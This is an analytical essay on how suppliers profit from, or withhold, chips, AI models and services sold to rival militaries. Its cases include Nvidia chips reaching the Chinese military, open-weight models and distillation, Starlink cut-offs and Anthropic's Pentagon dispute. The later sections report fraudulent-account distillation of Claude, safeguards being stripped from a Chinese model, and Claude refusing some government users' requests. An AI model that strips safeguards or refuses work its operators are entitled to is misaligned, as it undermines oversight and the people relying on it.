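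| Study | Period | Records searched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 2020 | 66,000 | 24 contracts for 97 AI chips |
| McFaul and Bresnick | 2023–2026 | Thousands | Hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware |
| WireScreen | 2019–2025 | More than 3,800 | More than 540 records naming particular chip models |

These results don't show how fast demand grew, because CSET searched purchases of every kind, while WireScreen's records already concerned high-end chips and computing. A count of tenders can also rise when purchases fail, since one unmet need can produce two records. According to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), a military computing institute failed to complete some purchases of American AI technology after the United States tightened its export rules in 2022 and 2023, and had to advertise them again in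 another form.

Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 of WireScreen's records, more than any other model, although the United States has barred its sale to China since October 2022. The A800, a version that Nvidia could legally sell in China for about another year, appears in 70, and the more powerful H100 in 58. Many of the orders are small. In January 2024 a military cyber unit wanted four servers with A100 chips that could run a password-cracking program, and in May 2025 a military laboratory asked for 16 H100s to help model infrared and electromagnetic signals.

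A tender shows that a unit wanted something and an award shows that a supplier agreed to provide it, but neither proves that the goods arrived. One military request for a robot dog with a Jetson module was later cancelled, according to CryptoRank. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, told The New York Times that the records show "directly and irrefutably" that American technology equips the Chinese military. Records without proof of delivery can't support a claim that strong. Still, some of the suppliers are large listed companies, and it is hard to believe that so many awards led to no deliveries.

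The records also omit some purchases. The Chinese military awarded nearly 2,000 secret contracts from March to December 2020, any of which could have included AI products, according to Wccftech's *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel’s Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army*.

Nvidia says China has more than enough domestic chips for its military. Its spokesman, John Rizzo, told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the tenders request. This is a good argument that the Chinese military doesn't depend on Nvidia for its largest systems. But a unit doesn't need 100,000 chips to crack passwords, and the continued requests suggest that some units still prefer Nvidia's chips for particular jobs. They have more alternatives than in 2020, since the military has also awarded contracts to companies that use Huawei's AI chips.

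### Resellers, smugglers and rented chips

None of these studies documents a direct sale from Nvidia to the Chinese military. WireScreen found 374 suppliers, from large technology companies to one-employee firms that existed only to bid for contracts from a single blacklisted buyer. Some military buyers asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, which made the purchases look domestic.

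Some of the resellers are publicly connected to Nvidia. The Wire China (2026) compared Nvidia's list of more than 120 Chinese partners with procurement records and found that since 2022 at least 23 of them had won contracts from organisations that the US government has blacklisted for their military ties. Another partner, SinoInfo, displays a letter from Nvidia authorising it to sell data-centre products, subject to restrictions on who may buy them. Just below the letter, SinoInfo lists two large Chinese missile makers among its own partners.

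Many of the 23 companies' contracts may not have involved Nvidia chips, and some sales of chips would have been legal. Companies in China can sell some less advanced Nvidia products, made outside the United States, even to blacklisted universities. One reseller, Shandong Yiran, said that none of its military contracts included Nvidia products and that it doesn't sell them to blacklisted customers. Nvidia said that any company can join its partner network and that members don't necessarily receive products. It didn't answer questions about how it checks its partners.

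Other chips reach China inside foreign companies' servers. Reuters, in an investigation carried by the South China Morning Post, found a dozen Chinese tenders for Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. Each purchase was for only a few servers. Gigabyte said it complied with Taiwanese law and international regulations.

Smugglers and resellers also bring chips through third countries. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit trade, used customs data to trace restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. In an earlier fact sheet, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), the group found universities and research institutes buying such chips, often in large mixed orders. Most of these buyers have links to the Chinese government and defence industry, but their stated purposes include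 medical research and the remote control of a container terminal, so a sale to such a university is not necessarily a military sale.

Military units can rent chips instead of buying them. WireScreen found that a Chinese military logistics force had signed an agreement with Paratera, a commercial computing company. The chips stay in a civilian data centre, and the military sends its work there. Nvidia is paid once, when the chip is first sold, while the data centre can keep earning rent from it.

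The sums reported for these routes vary enormously, and the largest has the weakest connection to the military.

| Transaction | Value | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contract in WireScreen's records | About $55 million | A cluster of 474 servers for a military university |
| Paratera agreement | About $2.8 million | Rented computing |
| Average contract in The Wire China's sample | About $250,000 | Goods that may not include Nvidia chips |
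| University purchases | $1.7 million | At least 56 chips, July 2025 to January 2026 |
| Shipments through third countries | $13.4 million | 50 shipments, 2023 to 2025 |
| Imports by Megaspeed, a Singapore company | $4.6 billion | All its Nvidia hardware, 2022 to 2025 |

C4ADS says that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China. That doesn't show that its chips went there, let alone to the military.

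By a rough calculation, the military contracts could add little to Nvidia's income. If each of WireScreen's 540 records had led to a contract worth $250,000, the total would be $135 million over seven years. That is about 0.1 per cent of one year's revenue for Nvidia, which would have received only part of it, because the price also covers the rest of the server and the resellers' margins. Even if secret purchases made the true total ten times larger, it would be about 1 per cent of one year's revenue.

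### Who profits from the military buyer

Suppose Nvidia sells a chip to a distributor for $25,000, and the last of several resellers sells it to a military institute for $40,000. Nvidia gains its ordinary profit on one more sale if it had chips to spare, but nothing if it could have sold that chip to another customer at the same price. The resellers share the $15,000 markup, some of which covers shell companies, delays and the risk of being caught. WireScreen found that export controls had raised the cost of acquiring chips at every stage, so the controls probably increase what military buyers pay without increasing what Nvidia earns.

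This is very different from the dealer in Vesperoni's model, who knows both buyers and charges each according to what that buyer would lose by refusing. Nvidia has few equals in advanced chips, but it doesn't negotiate with the Russian or Chinese military, so it can't use their fear of an opponent to charge them more. The resellers can, at least when supplies are short, but they compete for many tenders, which limits their prices. Jehiel and Moldovanu's model of resale fits better, because in it the final owner is the same whoever buys first.

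DJI resembles Vesperoni's dealer more closely, because both armies wanted its drones at the same time and it knew of their military use. Yet it stopped selling in both countries, even though it could have raised its prices.

How much Nvidia knows is less clear. WireScreen doesn't claim that Nvidia knew about the transactions it reported. But studies have described Chinese military demand for Nvidia's chips since 2022, so the company must know that some of its products may reach military buyers, even if it can't tell which. Nvidia is paid at the first sale, so it has little immediate financial reason to track where its chips go next. It has promised to cut off any Jetson distributor that it finds breaking American export controls.

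The political risk may give Nvidia a stronger reason to check where its chips end up. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, cited the WireScreen report as evidence that the United States needs export controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been lobbying for permission to sell more chips to China, the world's largest semiconductor market. A few million dollars' worth of chips in military hands could therefore cost Nvidia far more in lost civilian sales than it earned from them.

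## How copying changes the supplier's gain

Every chip smuggled into China was first sold, so Nvidia usually earns something on it, but an AI model can reach an army without anyone paying its developer. Selling a model to both sides in a rivalry could be very profitable because copies cost almost nothing to make, but other people can copy the model just as cheaply.

### The dealer's example with copying

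In the arms dealer example, A and B each pay 0.3 for three units of weapons, and the dealer makes 0.36 after production costs. If it sold software with the same effect on each side's share, it would have no production costs and could keep 0.6 minus development costs. Suppose development costs 0.2. The dealer would then make 0.1 by selling only to A and 0.4 by selling to both, so the second customer would quadruple the dealer's profit, compared with doubling it for weapons.

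Now suppose that a buyer who refuses the offer still has a chance, *c*, of getting a copy. If its rival has bought the software, the buyer ends up with a share of 0.5 if it gets a copy and 0.2 if it doesn't, which averages 0.2 + 0.3*c*. Paying guarantees it 0.5. The most it will pay is therefore:

*0.5 − (0.2 + 0.3c) = 0.3(1 − c)*

| Chance of getting a copy | Each buyer pays | Dealer receives | Profit after development costs of 0.2 |
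|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |

This extension of the example is an illustration, not a published result, and it assumes that copies are perfect and immediate. If the chance of copying is two thirds, the dealer only just recovers its development costs. If the dealer expects a higher chance, it won't develop the software.

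A customer's price falls only as its own chance of getting a copy rises. Suppose B is certain to copy the software but A can't. A will have 0.5 if it pays and 0.2 if it doesn't, so it will still pay 0.3. The Pentagon is in A's position when Chinese developers copy an American model, because it is unlikely to run the Chinese copy on its classified networks. The American company could still lose civilian customers, who are freer to use the copy. It also can't charge a customer for withholding the model from a rival that can download it.

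### Military use of open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with the hardware to run the model can almost certainly copy it. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) describes an early military example. Six researchers from three institutions, two of which belong to the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, adapted a version of Meta's open-weight model Llama into ChatBIT, a tool meant to process intelligence and help commanders make decisions. Two researchers at a state-owned aircraft maker also used Llama to work on jamming strategies for electronic warfare.

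ChatBIT's makers reported that it outperformed some models that were about 90 per cent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but they didn't say how they measured this or whether ChatBIT had entered service. They had trained it on only 100,000 military dialogue records. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president at Meta, doubted that so little data could add much.

Meta's terms forbid military use, but the company has few ways to enforce them once the model is public. Meta earned nothing from ChatBIT, and it probably lost no sale either, because its terms ruled out the Chinese military as a customer.

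Chinese military units now ask for Chinese models by name. Reuters (2025) found a dozen tenders that year mentioning DeepSeek's models and one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen, though it couldn't verify all the tenders it had seen. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents over six months. McFaul and Bresnick describe requests for DeepSeek systems to analyse flight paths, coordinate groups of uncrewed vehicles and support "psychological attack". As with chips, a tender doesn't prove that anyone delivered the system.

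DeepSeek may earn little from these tenders. According to the Jamestown Foundation, defence companies have won contracts to develop the tools, and a contractor can download the model for free and charge the military for building a system around it. Haver (2025) reports in *Artificial Eyes* that one contractor claims to have supplied the military with an intelligence model based on DeepSeek, and warns that companies selling such tools have reason to exaggerate how well they work.

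### What American businesses pay for Chinese models

Civilian customers provide better evidence of how free models affect a developer's income. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China reported on a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb and DoorDash told the chairs that neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

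At Airbnb, these models help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. That comes to at least $125,000, none of which went to the models' developers.

The committees found that the Chinese military had asked for some of the same model families that major American companies use. Like a dealer who arms both sides, the developers of these models have users in both countries, but many of those users pay nothing.

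A customer can also build a valuable product on someone else's model. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, based its own model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 at an implied value of $60 billion, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The price also covered Cursor's customers, staff and other software, so it doesn't show what Moonshot's model was worth.

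American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones per token, the small unit of text by which developers charge, according to Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026). A security specialist quoted in ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?* puts the saving from using Chinese models at 60 to 90 per cent. Airbnb's chief executive said the company used Qwen, a Chinese model, because it was "fast and cheap", and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) quoted this remark in an April letter to him.

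The largest price gap, 30-fold, would mean a saving of about 97 per cent, but it is not typical. A cheaper model may also need more tokens for the same job. If it needs five times as many, a 30-fold gap shrinks to sixfold.

Many customers have responded to the difference. In August 2026, 60 per cent of American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to switch models, but its figures leave out companies that run open-weight models on their own machines.

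The price gap doesn't show that American developers have had to cut their prices. A company with a clearly better model can keep charging more, at least to customers who need the better model. Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that Airbnb says its AI activity still runs overwhelmingly on American models.

### Distillation and stolen parameters

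Even if a developer keeps its model's parameters secret, others can copy some of the model's ability by training their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this with about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model, produced 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to improve a version of Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer said the method was attractive because the result of one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

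In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this on a far larger scale, through more than 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange had cost 5 cents, an invented figure, the total would have been about $800,000, very little compared with the cost of developing a leading model. In July 2026 a White House official said Moonshot may have run a covert platform for distilling American models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026). Moonshot denied building its Kimi K3 model this way.

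Military researchers use distillation too. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which drew on more than 80 papers and patents, describes a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit that wanted help with sensitive source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. Its researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run entirely inside military networks. OpenAI earned at most its usual fee for those queries, however long the military used the resulting model.

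Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so it doesn't directly lose Chinese customers to distillation there. Distillation harms it when the improved Chinese model competes for customers elsewhere. Alibaba's researchers, for example, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to produce training material for smaller Qwen models, and Airbnb now uses Qwen for work it might have paid an American company to do.

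Theft of the parameters would be worse for the developer, because the thief would have the complete model without training anything. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states must prioritize protecting the parameters of the most advanced systems. The allegations against Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax concern the outputs of American models rather than their parameters. There is much less public evidence of parameter theft, although a careful thief would leave the original in place, so its owner might never notice.

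| Way of copying | What the copier gets | What the developer earns | What the copier may lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | The published model | Usually nothing | Later versions, if the developer stops publishing |
| Distillation | Selected abilities | At most, fees for the queries | The model's other abilities |
| Theft | The whole model as it was that day | Nothing | Updates and support |

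### How quickly others catch up

Copying takes time, and a supplier can charge for its lead until others catch up. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to a January 2026 analysis by the research group Epoch AI, cited in Mahmood's (2026) testimony to Congress.

The gap can be shorter for particular skills. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept out of general release five months earlier because of its abilities. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute.

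A buyer will pay less for a seven-month lead than for a permanent one. Suppose a buyer in the dealer example would pay 0.3 for a year's use of the software, but knows that an equally good free model will appear after seven months. Buying now gives it an advantage for only seven of the twelve months, so it will pay 0.175. If the supplier has a better model ready by then, it can charge again, but it has to pay for development again, while a copier can wait and copy the result.

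An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason the lead is so short. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said that advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. If distillation explains most of the catching up, blocking fraudulent accounts should lengthen a supplier's lead, but it won't do much against a competitor that catches up through its own engineering. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too much on distillation could end up dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

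### What a copied model lacks

A copied model is seldom a complete military system, so suppliers can go on charging for whatever the copy lacks. Suppose any buyer can copy the dealer's software, but the copy alone is worth one unit of weapons instead of three. A buyer with the copy gets a third of the resources against a rival with the full system. It will still pay 0.17 to get the full system and raise its share to a half. If the copy is worth two units, the buyer will pay only 0.07.

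Most obviously, a state that copies a model still needs the compute to run it. In May 2025, the military laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to use with DeepSeek and Qwen models. It could download the models for free, but somebody had to pay for the chips. Hendrycks and his colleagues expect a state's power to depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has for running them. With twice as many chips, an army can use the same model to search twice as many satellite images.

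Classified data is harder for an outsider to copy, but an army can also struggle to use its own data. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote in 2023 that they lacked enough suitable text to train models for defence intelligence, partly because state secrets were difficult to use. A 2024 article in the Chinese military's newspaper said that a model can't replace up-to-date intelligence because it contains only information from its training data. A model company can't sell an army data that the army already owns, but a contractor with permission to work on that data has an advantage over one that has only the model.

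Integration, the work of fitting a model into a larger system, also protects some suppliers. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but said it could abandon most of its other uses almost immediately. Integration also protected Palantir, which kept its place in the Maven targeting system while other models replaced Claude.

Updates matter most when the leading models improve quickly. A downloaded model keeps working even if its developer changes the terms, but the army that uses it may have to pay for the next version or do without. The army also needs staff who can recognise the model's mistakes, and downloading a model doesn't provide them. Haver argues that the Chinese military will have to experiment with generative AI and assess the results accurately, or risk getting worse intelligence. Haver also considers it unclear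 how far the military will use these models in its intelligence work.

### Small models in weapons

Some of the most useful military AI may not need a leading model. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) criticise the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the compute used to train it. They point out that Ukraine is using models roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. These run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, which is about 14 times less powerful than the company's H200 data-centre chip. They also cite Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset for training a model to locate radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers.

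Chinese military researchers are also working on small models. Researchers at the National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse video and support targeting after losing communications. The Academy of Military Science tested a distilled target-recognition model on battlefield hardware in simulated operations at sea.

Gupta and Reddie write about export controls, not suppliers' profits. But if militaries mostly use cheap, specialised models in combat, companies with the largest models will have less to sell for that purpose. The money would go mainly to makers of drones, sensors and small computers, and to whoever can gather good images of enemy equipment. Even those suppliers might not be able to charge much for the model itself, since an enemy that captures a drone may be able to copy the model on it.

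The argument is weaker for other military tasks. A drone can recognise a tank using a model that can't write software, but a cyber unit needs a model that can find and exploit flaws in unfamiliar programs. The interest in Mythos Preview and Zhipu's model suggests that large models have an advantage in this work. Analysts who compare thousands of reports may also need a more general model than a drone does. The makers of leading models could therefore have valuable military customers even if few of their models are used in weapons.

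### Who gains when models are free

When a developer gives a model away, its users still have to run it. Airbnb says it uses its Chinese models only through approved US-based service providers. Those providers can charge for running the models even though Alibaba can't. An army that runs an open-weight model in its own data centre also has to buy servers.

Chip companies have a commercial reason to welcome free models, because customers who don't pay for a model have more to spend on hardware. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has praised Chinese open models, and Nvidia publishes open models of its own.

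But a cheaper model may also need less hardware for each task. If it needs a fifth as much compute, customers would have to give it five times as many tasks to spend as much on computing as before. Whether military demand would grow that much is uncertain. Drone video and intercepted messages could provide plenty of extra work, but an army needs people to act on the results, which could limit how much analysis it can use.

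The money Airbnb's service providers earn from Qwen is a gain from rivalry only to the extent that rivalry led China to release such good models for free.

### Releasing models to weaken a rival's suppliers

A state could release free models to hurt the companies that supply its rival. In the dealer example, if B's government published free software as good as the dealer's, and A was willing to use its enemy's software, neither side would pay for the dealer's version and the dealer's income would fall from 0.6 to nothing. But A's army would save 0.3, so the release would also help A as a customer.

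The United States is moving towards barring Chinese models from government use. An order made public in October 2026 banned DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies, and two House chairs want to keep Chinese models out of all federal contract work. Such bans protect American suppliers' sales to the government, but their civilian customers can still switch to free Chinese models. If enough do, the suppliers will have less money to develop the models the Pentagon wants next, even if they lose no military customers.

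The House Homeland Security Committee calls open release a deliberate Chinese strategy. China's State Council has ordered the development of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and the committee says state funds and subsidised compute are helping leading developers sustain heavy losses. Researchers at a Chinese state academy described an approach that combines cheap exports with lasting dependence on Chinese technology.

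Chinese open models have spread rapidly abroad. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen and argues that wide use helps developers improve their models, which then attract more users. *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* (Homeland Security News Wire) reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, partly funded by Japan's government, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3, and that Singapore's flagship model uses Qwen.

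This is good evidence that Beijing wants influence, but weaker evidence that it set out to damage American suppliers. Chinese developers also have ordinary business reasons to publish their models. They have said that market share matters more to them than revenue in the near term, and companies short of chips may find it easier to let foreign customers run the models on their own hardware. The House chairs are campaigning for tougher rules on Chinese technology.

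Chinese developers may also be making their models less freely available. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen without the parameters. The Chinese commerce ministry has proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and its draft could also restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. If the best Chinese models stop being free, American suppliers will be under less pressure to lower their prices. Some customers may stop using Chinese models even sooner. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing them out because of the geopolitical risk.

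## How the power to withhold changes the supplier's gain

A foreign supplier of a satellite network or hosted AI model can refuse, suspend or narrow an army's access after the sale. This power keeps customers paying, but it also lowers the price they are willing to pay. Suppliers have less of this power over models that customers have already downloaded. Cursor, for example, can keep running the Chinese models it has, even if Beijing stops their developers from publishing new ones.

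### What a supplier can withhold

Some products stop working as soon as the supplier decides, while others lose their value slowly.

| Product | How the supplier can withhold it | When the customer notices |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Refuse to ship them | As its existing chips age or its needs grow |
| Rented compute | Close the account | At once |
| Hosted model | Close the account, or train the model to refuse some tasks | At once |
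| Updates and support | Stop providing them | Over months, as its opponent's systems improve |
| Satellite link | Block particular terminals, areas or speeds | At once |

A supplier can withhold only part of a capability. A satellite company can disconnect terminals that move above a certain speed, which disables drones but leaves headquarters online. A model developer can train its model to refuse particular tasks, and the model will still refuse them on a closed military network that the developer can't reach. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, use the term "withdrawal leverage" for a supplier's ability to suspend, narrow, reprice or delay access. They argue that this ability changes the bargaining even when the supplier doesn't use it, especially once an army has built its procedures around one model. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure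 the size of the effect.

Sometimes the company's government decides whether to withhold. It can refuse an export licence or order the company to disconnect a customer, and the company may be worse off as a result.

### How the risk of a cut-off affects the price

In the dealer example, A pays up to 0.3 for three units of weapons because, with B armed, it would have 0.5 of the disputed resources with them and 0.2 without. Suppose instead that A buys a service with the same effect, and that there is a probability *w* that the supplier will cut it off when A needs it, while B is still supplied. A would then have 0.5 with probability 1 − *w* and 0.2 with probability *w*. Compared with the 0.2 it gets by refusing, the most it will pay is:

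*0.5(1 − w) + 0.2w − 0.2 = 0.3(1 − w)*

In this illustration, which is not a published result, charging by the month doesn't avoid the loss. A would pay the full 0.3 while the service worked and nothing after a cut-off, so the supplier could still expect only 0.3(1 − *w*).

A can also keep a backup. If the backup is worth one unit of weapons, A would be left with one unit against B's three.

| Chance of a cut-off | Most A will pay without a backup | Most A will pay with a backup |
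|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.167 |
| 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.083 |
| 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.042 |

If competition has already fixed the price of the service, the backup is worth 0.133*w* to A as insurance, where *w* is the probability A assigns to a cut-off. This value is zero if A trusts its supplier completely and 0.067 if A thinks a cut-off is as likely as not. Customers will spend more on doing without a supplier that uses its power to withhold the service more often.

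The supplier gains most from a customer that has given up its alternatives. At each renewal it can charge such a customer up to 0.3 instead of 0.167. It can also ask for a non-monetary concession, and A should be willing to make one worth up to 0.3 to keep the service. This fits Sislin's finding that American arms transfers had more influence on dependent customers.

### France's embargo on Israel

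France had been Israel's main supplier of combat aircraft for more than a decade when President Charles de Gaulle stopped deliveries of offensive weapons in June 1967, days before the Six-Day War. The embargo covered 50 Mirage 5 fighters that Israel had ordered. It didn't stop Israel from fighting and winning the war with the older Mirages it already had. De Gaulle extended the embargo to all arms in January 1969, after Israeli commandos raided Beirut's airport. The French air force eventually took the 50 fighters, and France refunded Israel.

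Israel turned to the United States, which agreed in 1968 to sell it Phantom fighters. Israel also began building its own fighters. Israel Aircraft Industries produced the Nesher, a near copy of the Mirage 5, and then the Kfir, a similar aircraft with an American engine. A Swiss engineer helped by selling Israel drawings of the Mirage's engine. Israel, once a customer of France, later competed with it by exporting the Kfir.

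Israel had begun developing an arms industry well before 1967, and the embargo made the work more urgent. But Israel still didn't become fully independent. In 1977 Washington used its control over the Kfir fighter's engine to block Israel from selling the plane to Ecuador.

France made up for its lost sales to Israel at the end of 1969, when it agreed to sell Libya more than 100 Mirages. That deal would have been much harder while France was arming Israel. A supplier can therefore gain by withholding from one customer if doing so lets it sell to that customer's enemies. American AI companies have less chance to do this because export controls limit whom they can sell to.

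### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army uses SpaceX's Starlink network to carry the video and commands for flying drones and directing artillery. In the autumn of 2022, Elon Musk ordered a senior SpaceX engineer to cut coverage near Beryslav, in the Kherson region, during a major Ukrainian offensive, according to a Reuters report based on three people familiar with the order (Kyiv Independent, *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*). The report said the order disrupted the offensive and "dented Kyiv's trust in Starlink" (republished in The Daily Asian Age, *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory*, 2025).

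Russian forces used Starlink too, although SpaceX bans its sale and use in Russia. They obtained terminals through unofficial importers and activated accounts in the names of people in other countries, according to The Insider's *No connection* (2026). SpaceX was presumably collecting subscription fees for terminals used by both armies, whether or not it knew.

By late 2025 Russian drones guided through Starlink were hitting targets 50 to 250 kilometres behind the front. At the end of January 2026 Ukraine blocked connections for terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour. In early February, with SpaceX's help, it disconnected every terminal in the country not registered with the authorities. Russian communications suffered badly, and Ukrainian forces retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week. The Insider expected Russia to fall back on cables and old-fashioned telephone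 lines. Russia also tried to get round the block through bribery and pressure, according to Ukrainian sources cited in blue News' *Musk and Ukraine cut off the Russians' network*.

Cutting off the opponent can be worth as much to a customer as the service itself. In the dealer example, a buyer with three units gets half of the resources against an equally armed rival and 80% against an unarmed one. Any price SpaceX charged Ukraine for disconnecting the Russians isn't public.

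On the morning of 14 October 2026, a speed limit hit Ukraine as well, and Ukrainian drones began losing their connections above 160 kilometres an hour. The limit fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres an hour on 15 October and rose again on 16 October. Several operations failed. Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026) reports that an adviser to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was among those who blamed SpaceX. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) cites reports that the Trump administration, then in a dispute with Zelensky, was behind the restrictions.

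If those reports are right, Washington held the power and SpaceX carried out its decision. Washington showed that it could hurt Ukraine's army without crippling it, but it is unclear what Washington got in return. SpaceX had little to gain and was blamed first. It also had little money at risk. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said in March 2025 that his country was paying about $50 million a year for Ukraine's service, which is less than 0.1 per cent of SpaceX's current revenue. He added that Poland would have to look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable.

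Ukraine has not found a replacement. A month after the October restrictions, *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina 2026) described drones using SpaceX's links to hit moving vehicles, sometimes hundreds of kilometres behind the front. Zelensky has also said that his defence ministry asked for American approval, and more than $1 billion in funding, to use Starlink over Russian territory (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*). A customer that knows its supplier is unreliable may still want more of the service, because the alternative is to fight without it.

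### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Cloud storage is easier to replace. In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was keeping a vast collection of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and some of its employees were already protesting against its work for the Israeli military. In September, after an internal review supported parts of the story, Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

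According to Davies and Abraham, the unit had already moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands, within days of their first article, and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft enforced its terms and eased the pressure from staff, but it lost some business. The unit apparently lost little beyond the cost of moving. The power to cut off a customer is worth much less when a competitor sells nearly the same service.

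### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic limited what the Pentagon could do with Claude but didn't withdraw it. The Pentagon began using the model in March 2025 under a policy for government customers, and six months later insisted on the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped every restriction except those on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. This account comes from the company's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

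The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's two remaining limits, even though the company had seemed to be in a strong position as the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. After designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove the company's products, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

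The Pentagon had based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to the company against the military's need to secure AI during a war.

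The two courts then reached opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the designation made under a law that covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The judge found that a company openly enforcing the limits in its contract didn't fit that description, and that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. On 25 September the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law, which covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive.

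The appeals court treated a supplier's power to withhold as a defect in its product when it upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Claude had already refused some government users' requests, and Anthropic and the government had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that contractors would now have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing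 Bid*.

Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract because it kept its two limits, which it valued for reasons other than profit. It also lost whatever contractors would have paid to use Claude in military work. The Pentagon had to replace a model it had relied on.

Wei and Shu recommend that armies prepare for such disputes by keeping the rules, the records and the final approval of any action in software they own, and by treating commercial models as interchangeable. The Pentagon already has much of that protection because it has eight suppliers. If armies can swap one model for another in days, suppliers will lose most of their leverage.

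### Nvidia's terms in China

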